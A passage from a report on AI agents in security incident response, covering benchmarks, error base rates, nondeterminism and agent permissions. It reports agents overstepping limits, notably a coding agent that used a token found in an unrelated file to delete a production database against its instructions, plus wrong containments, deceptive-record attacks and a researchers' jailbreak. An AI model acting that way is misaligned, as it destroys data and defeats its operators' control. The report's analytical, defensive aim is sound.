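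The number of test scenarios also differs between the paper and the leaderboard. The paper describes 40 evaluation scenarios, all at "standard" difficulty. The leaderboard lists 60, which Barnes has elsewhere divided equally among three difficulty levels. That would leave only 20 standard scenarios, yet each model completed 40 standard episodes. If each model ran the same 20 scenarios twice, the results are less certain than they would be with 40 different scenarios. Even with 40, the paper reports a margin of error of ±5 to 15 percentage points, which doesn't account for variation between runs of the same scenario.

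Barnes did not test human analysts on the same incidents. People under time pressure might also isolate a legitimate computer in many of them, particularly with planted evidence and a limit of 15 steps. Without that comparison, the results don't show whether the models make more mistakes than the people they might replace.

The test conditions may have affected the models' willingness to act. Their instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which could have encouraged them to use it. Responses could be at most 600 tokens, or a few hundred words. According to the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 ran without the extra reasoning they can do before answering. A company might well configure its agent differently. Barnes also noticed during development that models acted less often when the evidence lacked realistic details about its source, so a cruder simulation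 would have made them look more cautious.

GPT-5.2 regularly isolated the second computer involved in the attacker's movement through the network. The scoring counted this as a mistake, but an experienced analyst might do the same as a precaution and reconnect the machine later. GPT-5.2 also blocked harmless billing and human-resources domains, which would be harder to justify.

Newer models have since overtaken all eight that OpenSec tested. OpenSec's results give little reason to assume that the newer ones are better, though they may be. Sonnet 4.6 made wrong containments in about twice as many episodes as Sonnet 4.5, and text disguised as routine records succeeded against it about twice as often. Sonnet 4.6 acted in every episode, which explains part of the difference.

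Barnes also trained a small open model on OpenSec's scoring. The trained model contained something in 75 percent of episodes and contained a wrong target in 70 percent. It contained fewer than half of the true targets. He concludes that it learned to act less often but no more accurately. He gives no results for the model before training, so the experiment mainly shows that one attempt with these rewards did not produce a good response agent.

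### Tests of planning and recovery

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested 23 newer language models on a different part of the job. The models had read-only access to the disks of 10 compromised computers, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. For each computer, they wrote reports on the intrusion and a repair plan. Three of the 23 models then graded the reports and plans against a total of 280 checkpoints.

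Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 79 percent of the available points for finding problems and 65.7 percent for planning repairs. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7 percent for finding problems but only 36 percent for planning. Wang and colleagues attribute most of this gap to incomplete repairs. For example, a model would correctly recommend stopping a malicious program but fail to recommend replacing the passwords the program had exposed.

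The two tests score different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict OpenSec's, though it looks like the reverse. SecRespond has many problems to find on each disk and gives points for completeness, so omissions are the natural way to lose points. No model carried out any part of its plan, so the benchmark does not measure collateral damage. The closest criteria are whether the reports consider the effect on the business and whether the plans include checking the repair. The models seldom suggested confirming that normal services still worked after the cleanup, and an agent that carried out a plan without that check could break a service and report success.

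Written procedures helped a good deal. Wang and colleagues gave some models a general investigation routine and report templates drawn from a professional response team's practice. GPT-5.4's planning score on one computer rose from 26 to 83 percent. But the same material made GLM-5.1's detection worse on two computers, possibly because the model stopped looking when it finished the routine.

An agent might avoid some wrong containments by predicting an action's result before taking it. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, built an agent that does this with a fairly small language model. The agent describes the state of an incident with six yes-or-no facts: whether the attack is contained, its extent is known, the evidence is safe, the attacker is out, the system is better protected against a repeat, and services are working again.

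At each decision the model proposes three possible actions. It then simulates three recoveries from each one, predicting the next state and the next action until all six facts are true. The agent averages the cost of each action's three recoveries and chooses the action with the lowest average. Afterward it compares the alerts it predicted with those that arrive. If they differ substantially, GPT-5.2 suggests a different hypothesis about the attack and the agent plans again.

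Gao and colleagues report recovery up to 23 percent faster than with much larger general-purpose models. They measure recovery time by the number of steps. Each action adds one unit, or two if GPT-5.2 judges it superfluous, and a plan that never reaches full recovery scores 20. Isolating one laptop therefore adds as much as isolating the company's only file server.

The agent's instructions include minimizing unnecessary disruption, but its simulation could not show much disruption. Each of the six facts can change from false to true but never back, so if an action broke a working service, the simulated state could not record it. A version that predicted which services each action would interrupt, and penalized the agent for those interruptions, would be much more relevant to the problem of containing the wrong target.

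The agent would also need to be faster. It took about 20 minutes on average to plan five actions, while CrowdStrike reports that the average intruder reaches a second computer in 29 minutes. It predicted alerts worst during normal activity, scoring 0.57 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for the most common kinds of attack.

### Newer tests with live containment

A few tests from 2026 let agents take real actions on test networks. In *PocketAgents* (2026), agents could block network connections during a simulated break-in. They contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials, and the first block came 26 to 76 seconds after the first request to the language model. According to the paper, the trials included no harmless activity, so they cannot provide a false positive rate.

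In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the harm a defender causes. Their system uses fixed rules for familiar attacks and a language model for those the rules miss. They tested it with seven kinds of attack on two networks of real machines. The overall score includes a penalty for defensive collateral, which means isolating or restarting a computer the attacker has not reached. Adding the language model never made containment worse on attacks the rules already handled, and it stopped some that the rules could not. Because all seven scenarios are attacks, the results still don't show how the system behaves when there is no intruder.

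*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test, based on the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack, that would require agents to recommend containment actions. The test has no results yet.

Using several agents doesn't guarantee that one will correct another's mistake. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a single simulated incident in which an agent standing in as incident lead isolated the wrong remote-access gateway. A second agent traced the attack to a different gateway and asked for the target to be changed. The first replied that it had no authority to change it, and the final record still named the wrong machine.

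### Harmless alerts and the base rate

Suppose that 10 of a SOC's 10,000 alerts are real, and that an agent contains 95 percent of those but also acts on 1 percent of the harmless ones. It will make about 9.5 correct containments and 100 wrong ones, so fewer than 9 percent of its containments will be right.

The general formula is:

share of containments that are right = (r × d) ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

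Here r is the share of alerts that are real attacks, which statisticians call the base rate. The share of real attacks that the agent contains is d, and the share of harmless alerts that it contains is f. The result depends heavily on r, even when the agent's behavior stays the same:

| Real attacks per 10,000 alerts | Correct containments | Wrong containments | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
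| 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% |

With 10 real attacks, only 9 percent of the agent's containments would be right even if it caught all 10. Reducing f, the share of harmless alerts the agent acts on, has much more effect than catching more attacks. If the agent acted on one harmless alert in 1,000, about half of its containments would be right. For nine out of ten to be right, it could act on only about one harmless alert in 9,500.

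Slankamenac's figure of one or two percent is the share of an agent's actions that are mistakes. That is a far stricter standard than acting on one or two percent of harmless alerts. If 10 of every 10,000 alerts are real attacks, an agent could meet it only by acting on about one harmless alert in 50,000 to 100,000. At the 3,000 alerts a day that Fuchs gives for enterprises, that is roughly one wrong containment every two to five weeks. An agent that acted on 1 percent of harmless alerts would make about 30 wrong containments a day.

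OpenSec cannot be used to estimate f because it has no harmless incidents, but its four-model results suggest how many wrong containments real attacks might add. If each of the 10 real attacks in the example led to slightly more than one wrong containment, as in those results, that would add about 12 to the 100 caused by harmless alerts. In this example, how the agent handles harmless alerts affects the total much more than its accuracy during an attack.

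The best data on harmless alerts come from Amazon Web Services. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's investigation agent on 794 simulated cases, 475 of them attacks and 319 harmless. The agent missed 14 of the attacks and judged 85 of the harmless cases (27 percent) to be malicious. The paper's breakdown by type of attack adds up to about 100 such errors, so the true rate may be nearer 31 percent. In the malicious-file category, the agent misjudged more than half of the harmless cases.

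The paper estimates that human analysts mistake 20 to 30 percent of harmless alerts for attacks and miss 10 to 15 percent of real attacks. If those estimates are right, the agent is about as good as people at dismissing false alarms and better at recognizing attacks. However, the human figures come from general operational data, and no analysts reviewed the 794 cases used to test the agent.

The agent in SIR-Bench only classified cases and took no containment action. Begimher and colleagues give far more weight to missed attacks than to false alarms, on the grounds that a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but does no direct harm to security. That weighting is reasonable when an analyst reads the verdicts, but if the verdicts automatically disabled accounts, 85 people or services in the test might have lost access.

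In SIR-Bench, 60 percent of the cases were real attacks, which the paper describes as close to the share its authors see in production. With that mixture, 84 percent of the agent's malicious verdicts were right. If only 10 in 10,000 alerts were real attacks and the error rates stayed the same, less than half of one percent of those verdicts would be right. The second figure is too low, because the harmless cases in SIR-Bench were deliberately suspicious and many ordinary alerts would be easier to dismiss. Even so, an agent that is useful where attacks make up most of the alerts could be disastrous where they are rare. An organization can raise the share of correct verdicts by having rules or people remove obviously harmless alerts before the rest reach the agent.

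When Boboila and colleagues gave language models raw security logs, precision fell to 3.8 percent even for the best model, so about 96 percent of what it flagged was wrong. Their system therefore filters the logs first, condensing them into a short list of suspicious findings.

An organization can estimate f for its own alerts before letting an agent contain anything. The agent could run for a few weeks in an audit mode like Defender's while analysts check the actions it proposes. If it proposed no wrong containment across 30,000 harmless alerts, the true rate would probably be below one in 10,000. At 3,000 alerts a day this would take about ten days, but the organization would have to restart the count if it changed the model or its instructions.

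## Why an agent's actions vary and can be new

A response agent that receives the 3:10 a.m. finance alert twice might disable the account the first time and isolate the office computer the second, whereas a playbook would take the same action both times. The agent's actions can differ because of random choices in the model, rounding in the computers that run it, the evidence the agent happens to collect, or a new version of the model.

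### Four sources of variation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. An agent also writes its choice of tool and target as tokens, so a random draw can change what the agent does as well as how it words its report.

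*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on agents that test software for weaknesses, reports that two customers repeated a scan of unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. It also calculates that if an agent's run contains L random decisions, and each has a probability of at most κ of coming out the same way twice, then two runs match throughout with a probability of at most κ^L. With 30 decisions and a κ of 0.95, this limit is about 21 percent.

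The paper recommends taking decisions away from the model and calls this far more effective than lowering the temperature, but by its own formula the two can work about equally well. Halving the number of decisions to 15 raises the limit to 46 percent, and halving each decision's chance of differing raises it to 47 percent. Taking a decision away is still more dependable, because ordinary code makes that decision the same way every time, while a model can vary even at temperature zero.

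An agent's actions can vary because computers round numbers, and the total of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a compact number format that many language models use, and gets different totals from two different orders. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that batch size can change the order of the additions. An agent's decision could therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service at that moment.

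The differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. On another setup, "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the two answers diverged from there. They ran four small open models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 setups, though on a larger set it was about 1 point. The variation almost disappeared when the computers calculated with 32-bit numbers.

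An organization that runs its own model can choose more precise arithmetic, but one that rents a model over the internet usually cannot. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a correction with less overhead, which adds less than 4 percent to the response time on the chip it tested. This correction reduces the differences but does not guarantee identical outputs, which can matter for exact replay and audit trails, according to the paper.

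The evidence an agent gathers can change its decision much more visibly. Given the finance alert, an agent might find a business trip in the calendar and stop before it opens the file server's log. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods of investigating alerts, all using GPT-4.1 and the same search tools. Of 225 alerts that came from an attack, all five methods caught the same 32 and missed the same 26. Some methods caught the other 167 and others missed them.

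Searches that found nothing were especially misleading. ReAct, a common method that chooses each search after seeing the result of the last, dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3 percent when at least one did. Alerts with few related records may be harder to judge, which would explain part of the gap. Each method ran only once per alert, so the results can't separate the effect of the method from random variation between runs.

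In a working network, the agent's environment also changes between runs. Logs grow, and a search may time out. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists time limits, retries and unstable replies from outside services among the causes of different results on the same task.

Model updates differ from all this because they change every later run. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 models in the same incident-analysis agent. One of them, o3-mini, failed to call its tools correctly until the researchers added an instruction always to do so before responding. GPT-5 triggered policy-violation errors until they used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. An update could therefore make a company's agent stop acting, or make it act more readily, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in OpenSec compared with its predecessor. Vendors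 had retired two of the 11 models by October 2025, and the researchers could not run one of those two on new tasks. A company that can no longer run its old model can't find out what its old agent would have done with a new alert.

### How consistently agents repeat a task

The same study repeated its security tasks three times with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. Scores varied little in most categories, though GPT-4o's varied more on medium and hard tasks. The models sometimes used different commands for similar questions, and one wrong command could lead to a series of errors.

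In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how consistently agents chose tools and, separately, how consistently they filled in the details of each request. He ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same request, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 and the details scored 0.69. For deliberately vague tasks, the details scored only 0.52. When two runs differed, the first difference appeared within two steps in 60 percent of cases.

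Yagubyan concludes that variation in the details is harmless, because it did not predict failure on his tasks. That is plausible when the detail is the wording of a message. But when an agent calls a tool that isolates computers, the detail is the computer's name, and an agent that reliably picks the right tool but not the right name will sometimes isolate the wrong computer. His models were also older and ran at a temperature of 1.

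Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, including some as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded, and averaged the scores over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. By this strict measure, every model had low consistency, and newer models were not reliably more consistent than older ones. The types of action a model took varied less between attempts than the order in which it took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a more capable model knows more ways to do a task.

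Variation tends to concentrate in a few tasks. In *ContractBench* (2026), which also used temperature zero, eight tasks accounted for most of the variation, and the other 25 gave nearly the same result every time. *ARIA* (2026), a study of agents that test car infotainment systems, ran six scenarios five times each. Scenarios of one to three steps always ended the same way, while those of more than seven were less stable. The unstable runs mostly failed to finish, and the agent never reached opposite verdicts on the same scenario. Results on other long tasks vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model scored 0.80 and 0.10 in two runs of one business-software task.

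By contrast, *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) reports no variation in the quality of its agents' advice. But all its trials used one incident, a failure of a sign-in service, and ContractBench suggests that agents' results would look stable on most individual tasks.

None of these studies repeated live containment decisions. Habibzadeh and colleagues found that response had received less research than detection or analysis, so the gap isn't surprising. The finance alert resembles the unstable tasks more than the stable ones because it is ambiguous and takes many steps.

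### What a clean replay test can show

One way to test an agent is to replay old alerts whose correct handling is known and count the mistakes. Suppose the agent makes none in n replays. If its true error rate is p, and the replays are independent, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

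The 3 in the formula appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean replays, the rate of wrong actions could still be 1 percent. The same formula gives the audit run of 30,000 alerts suggested earlier. A playbook with two branches might need only two replays.

The limit holds only for alerts like those in the test. Replaying one alert 300 times says a great deal about that alert and almost nothing about others. Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of an average score as

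σ_b² ÷ n + σ_w² ÷ (nT)

where n is now the number of different cases, T is the number of runs of each, σ_b² is the variance between cases and σ_w² is the variance between runs of one case. With a fixed total of runs, nT stays the same, so only a larger n makes the estimate more precise. If the variance between cases is five times the variance between runs, running 100 cases four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than running 10 cases 40 times each.

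Running every alert just once can miss mistakes that an agent makes only some of the time. An agent that isolates the wrong server one time in ten will pass a single replay 90 percent of the time, and ten in a row 35 percent of the time. A sensible compromise is to run many alerts once, then repeat the ambiguous ones and those where a mistake would do the most damage.

Replays are also poor at testing anything after the first containment action. If nobody disabled the finance manager's account in the original incident, the recorded logs can't show whether her session would have stayed open after the account was disabled. A simulated network can show this, but only as realistically as its builders modeled it.

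### New actions and new sequences

An agent can surprise its owners by taking an action nobody provided for, such as writing a command that changes a router's settings, or by combining permitted actions in an order nobody considered. Limiting the agent to a fixed set of tools prevents only the first kind of surprise.

An agent that has ten tools and takes six steps can follow 10^6, or one million, different sequences. At a minute each, testing them all would take nearly two years. If every tool could also act on any of 1,000 computers, the agent would have 10,000 choices at each step and 10^24 possible sequences. Most would be pointless and many harmless, but actions that are safe alone can cause an outage together. Suppose a company has two sign-in servers, either of which can do the job alone. Isolating one has little effect, so a test of that action would pass. If the agent isolates the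 second an hour later because of a different alert, nobody can sign in.

Some agents are not limited to a fixed list of actions. The agent in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* could run any analysis program from a command line and install others as needed. It worked in an isolated environment, on copies of the evidence. On a production server, the same freedom would let an agent stop services or delete files with commands that nobody had listed or tested.

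Tsegai and colleagues gave their agents four ways to search security records and a tool for looking up computers. These tools could not do any damage, but they were all an agent had, which limited what it could find out. The researchers note that an agent would need more tools to see account roles, approved maintenance and change records, which would settle some ambiguous alerts. An agent with only these tools could not have learned that the contractor in the finance example had permission to move files overnight. Nie and colleagues write in their review that the range of available actions largely determines which security tasks an agent can do.

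An agent that can only choose among ten tested playbooks has ten possible responses to an alert. But if its chosen playbook disabled the account and left the session open, the agent would have no way to end the session. Investigation and containment can have different limits. An agent could have broad freedom to search copies of the logs but only a short menu of actions that cut off a computer or an account. This would keep much of the flexibility that makes a language model useful while ruling out new containment actions, though new sequences of actions would still be possible.

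### Why variation can limit the damage

Variation makes an agent harder to test, but it can also stop one mistake from repeating everywhere. Suppose a harmless new program triggers alerts on 1,000 computers at once, and the agent has a 1 percent chance of wrongly isolating each one. On average, 10 computers lose their connection whether or not the errors tend to coincide, but the actual number varies more if they do.

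Let N be the number of computers, p the chance of an error on each, and r the correlation between the errors on any two of them. An r of 0 means that the errors are independent, and an r of 1 means that either all the decisions are wrong or none are. Count each wrong isolation as 1 and each correct decision as 0. The average total is then Np. Each computer contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total. Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of computers contributes a further r × p(1 − p), because errors that tend to occur together make extreme totals more likely. Adding these up gives

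variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The standard deviation is the square root of that. For 1,000 computers and an error rate of 1 percent:

| How the decisions relate | Correlation r | Average number wrongly isolated | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| Slightly correlated errors | 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| One rule decides for all | 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

If a single rule controls all 1,000 computers, there is a 1% chance that it takes all of them offline, much as one faulty McAfee pattern disabled computers in many places. If the errors are independent, an average of ten computers go offline, and the chance of losing more than 20 is below one in 500. A help desk can reconnect ten computers in a morning, but if all 1,000 are offline, its own computers are probably offline too.

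With 1,000 computers, even a correlation of 0.1 between errors makes the standard deviation ten times as large as it would be if the errors were independent, because the computers form almost a million ordered pairs.

Independent errors have drawbacks too. They recur with every new program, whereas an engineer can correct a bad rule once. They are also harder to catch in a small trial. If a bad rule would isolate every computer, trying it on ten machines first will expose it. With independent errors at a rate of 1 percent, the same trial would show nothing wrong about nine times out of ten.

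Disagreement between runs can also be a warning. In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), a model proposes several actions, such as isolating a database server or blocking an address, and predicts how long recovery would take after each. Predictions of 10, 12 and 11 give a consistency score of 0.55 out of 1, while predictions of 5, 60 and 120 give a score of almost zero. The second set might be unreliable, but it might also be right if one action is much better than the others. A low score is therefore a much better reason to gather more evidence than to reject the action.

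In Tsegai and colleagues' test, an agent that acted only when all five methods flagged an alert would have missed most attacks. It would have responded to just 32 of the 225 attack alerts, though it would have made no wrong containments among the 1,022 harmless ones. An agent that acted when any single method flagged an alert would have responded to 199 of the attack alerts, but also to 143 harmless ones.

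### How far models share their errors

Using several models reduces the damage only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the HuggingFace leaderboard, compared with about 13 percent for random guessing. On the Helm leaderboard, the figures were 60 percent and 33 percent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

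Voting may not help much in that case. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but it was often outvoted.

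These percentages can't be used as r in the formula, because r depends on how often two models are wrong about the same cases. The percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. When the only choice is whether to isolate a computer, there is only one wrong answer, so two agents that are both wrong always agree.

In a closer match, Mustahsan and colleagues ran the same agents up to 64 times per question and calculated the intraclass correlation, σ_b² ÷ (σ_b² + σ_w²), which is the share of total variance that comes from differences between questions. It equals the correlation between two runs on the same question, so it corresponds to r when one agent judges 1,000 copies of the same alert. On general-assistant tasks it ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. Those values would give a standard deviation of 55 to 88 computers in the example, closer to the result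 for the single rule than to the result for independent errors. However, the tasks were unrelated to security and the agents failed far more than 1 percent of them, so r for rare containment errors could be quite different. A company could estimate r for its own agent by replaying each of several hundred alerts many times.

Agents can also share errors because they read the same material. When Tsegai and colleagues had the model review its own decisions in the same conversation, one method corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79, and another corrected 25 and introduced 132. They then divided the work among three roles, all using the same model. A Strategist investigates and proposes a decision, an Adversary challenges it without seeing the Strategist's reasoning, and a Judge decides. In 1,247 cases, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly rejecting a proposal to escalate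 a harmless alert. Apparently a model can catch some of its own errors if it doesn't have to read the reasoning that led to them.

The system still needs adequate evidence. On a second simulated network, it missed one attack because the Strategist's search had returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge received the same incomplete record and agreed with the Strategist.

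## What an agent's permissions let it break, and what can be undone

An agent's permissions limit what a wrong decision can break, whatever caused the decision. An agent that can only search logs cannot disconnect anyone, but few response agents can do their job with so little access. In the finance example, the agent needs permission in the endpoint software to isolate the office computer, and in the identity system, which controls who can sign in, to disable the finance manager's account. If the thief got the password through a phishing email, the security team will want the agent to remove the same email from other mailboxes, which requires access to those mailboxes. The agent needs firewall access to block the thief's internet address. If the stolen account can also manage the company's rented servers, the agent needs cloud permissions too.

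Each permission is easy to justify because some attacks would go uncontained without it. Different teams may grant these permissions months apart, but one process ends up holding them all. If the agent mistakes a contractor's approved overnight file transfer for an attack, it could disable the account, isolate the computer, block the new storage system's address and shut down the rented server. If four teams each controlled one of those systems, four people would have to make the same mistake to cause that much disruption.

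Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, part of its Defender products, already combines many of these powers. It uses a collection of machine-learning models, including small language models, so it resembles a response agent but is not a clear example of one. Microsoft lists actions that isolate computers, block network addresses and disable accounts in both its office and cloud identity systems. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it was extending the system to data from Amazon's cloud, the email security company Proofpoint and the identity company Okta. In August 2026, a notice from Microsoft (2026) described a single workflow in which security staff can disable all the supported accounts linked to one person, with release planned to begin in mid-October. This is useful when an intruder controls several of those accounts, but it also means that a mistake about the person can disable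 more accounts.

A permission can also reach further than its name suggests. Expel, a security monitoring company, disables accounts by opening a remote session through Defender's endpoint software on a domain controller, the server that manages accounts in many office networks. An "endpoint" permission that covers domain controllers is therefore also an identity permission, which someone reviewing an agent's permissions one at a time could easily miss.

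### Antivirus software has deeper but narrower powers

An antivirus engine usually has more power over a single computer than an agent does. It can stop programs and remove files that Windows needs, as McAfee's did. But it can take only a few kinds of action, and it can't disable an employee's account, change firewall rules or delete a cloud database.

Microsoft Defender restricts orders to stop and quarantine a file. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a file*, security staff cannot give such an order if Microsoft signed the file or it belongs to another trusted publisher. One order can cover at most 1,000 computers, and Defender first warns staff if the file is widely used. A check like the signed-file rule would have protected svchost.exe in 2010.

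A program can check a file's digital signature, but nothing similar marks the account that runs payroll or the firewall rule a warehouse depends on. Someone has to list such accounts and rules in every system the agent can reach, and keep the list current.

### A coding agent deletes a production database

In April 2026, a coding agent used a permission that nobody had meant to give it. Coding agents write and run software for developers, so the case is only an analogy for security response. The incident involved PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026).

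According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday, April 24, it was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that works as a password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task.

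Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. The agent used it to send a single request, which deleted the production database and the backups stored with it. This took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails.

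When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Crane's stronger point is that the agent was under written instructions not to run destructive commands, but nothing outside the model enforced them. He argues that enforcement belongs in the API and its tokens.

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms most of this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* but disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token had full power. He says narrower ones existed, though he concedes that Railway had not made the choice obvious. He lists tokens limited to one project or one environment, so a staging token would have protected the production database. But only the permissions that Railway offers to outside applications seem to distinguish between kinds of action,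 so a token created for changing domains in production might still have been able to delete the data there.

Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters, and Abdelwahab reports that the company restored the database. The deletion had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. According to Crane, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover anything more than 30 hours after the deletion, and by then PocketOS was running on the three-month-old copy.

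Other customers had little reason to expect a recovery. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Customers who deleted a volume through the website dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

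On May 1, Railway (2026) announced that API deletions would have the same 48-hour delay. The delay helps even when someone has chosen the wrong token, but someone still has to notice the deletion in time. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a business that closed for the weekend would have discovered it on Monday, after the 48 hours had run out.

### The disputed outages at Amazon

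Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had a less serious incident in December 2025. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people who said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system that customers used. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. They also described an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another of its AI tools. In both cases, the engineers could make changes without a second person's approval, which was unusual.

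Amazon blames user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls". It says the December event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. It calls the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". The Financial Times had quoted the company as saying that "both instances" were user error and that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon's statements are consistent if the second event happened but affected only internal systems.

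The two accounts of December differ more about blame than about what happened. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and it argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Those permissions would have allowed either to do so. But in its public reply Amazon doesn't address the report that Kiro itself chose to delete the environment. That choice matters because the engineer's excessive permissions might have done no harm for years if nobody had thought to use them that way.

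### Restricting what an agent can use

The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the permissions the task requires. Microsoft (2026) argues that this matters more for agents because they chain actions across several systems without a person approving each step.

At PocketOS, least privilege would have meant a token that could only change domains. Restricting just the permissions the agent was supposed to use would not have been enough, because the agent went looking for others. Least privilege has to cover every credential the agent can reach, including those in forgotten files. At Amazon, a role that could modify the Cost Explorer environment but not delete it would have stopped the reported action, provided the task didn't require deletion.

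Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours. If Crane's token had expired once he finished with the domains, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. Railway now offers AI tools a connection that uses short-lived tokens and stores none on the developer's disk. Expiry probably would not have helped at Amazon, because the engineer was using the permissions at the time.

A separate identity gives the agent its own account instead of a person's. Microsoft (2025) is testing this in Windows, where agents get standard accounts. At PocketOS, a separate account might have kept the agent from reading the token, but only if the file holding it was outside the folders the agent needed for its work. At Amazon, the tool would not have inherited the engineer's permissions, though an administrator could still have given its account too many. Separate identities also make it much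 easier to tell from the logs whether a person or an agent took an action.

None of these controls helps when a person carries out an agent's bad advice. In March 2026, Amazon described an incident on its shopping site in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Even a tool with no permission to change anything could have caused that incident.

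Least privilege is harder to apply to response agents than to coding agents, because a response agent's task can require broad permissions. An intruder who controls an administrator's account is among the most dangerous, and disabling that account takes a highly privileged role, as Attic Security notes in its instructions. An agent needs this role to contain the worst attacks, but the role also lets it lock out the people who would correct its mistakes. Pressure to respond quickly pushes organizations toward granting the role. In December 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) called for faster containment of intrusions carried out by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

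One partial solution is to give the privileges to a separate program that accepts only a few kinds of request from the agent. Defender's identity tools work this way for human staff. According to Microsoft, the system first checks that the person making a request has a suitable role. Software on the domain controller then disables the account, using that server's own privileges. An agent using this setup could ask for an account to be disabled but couldn't run other commands on the domain controller. With a remote session like the one Expel uses, it might be able to run almost any command.

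Restrictions can also depend on the target. Microsoft says Defender's automatic isolation currently applies only to workstations, so it cannot take a file server offline. For domain controllers and some other essential servers, Defender can block only particular kinds of traffic and leave the rest running.

### How to reverse each action

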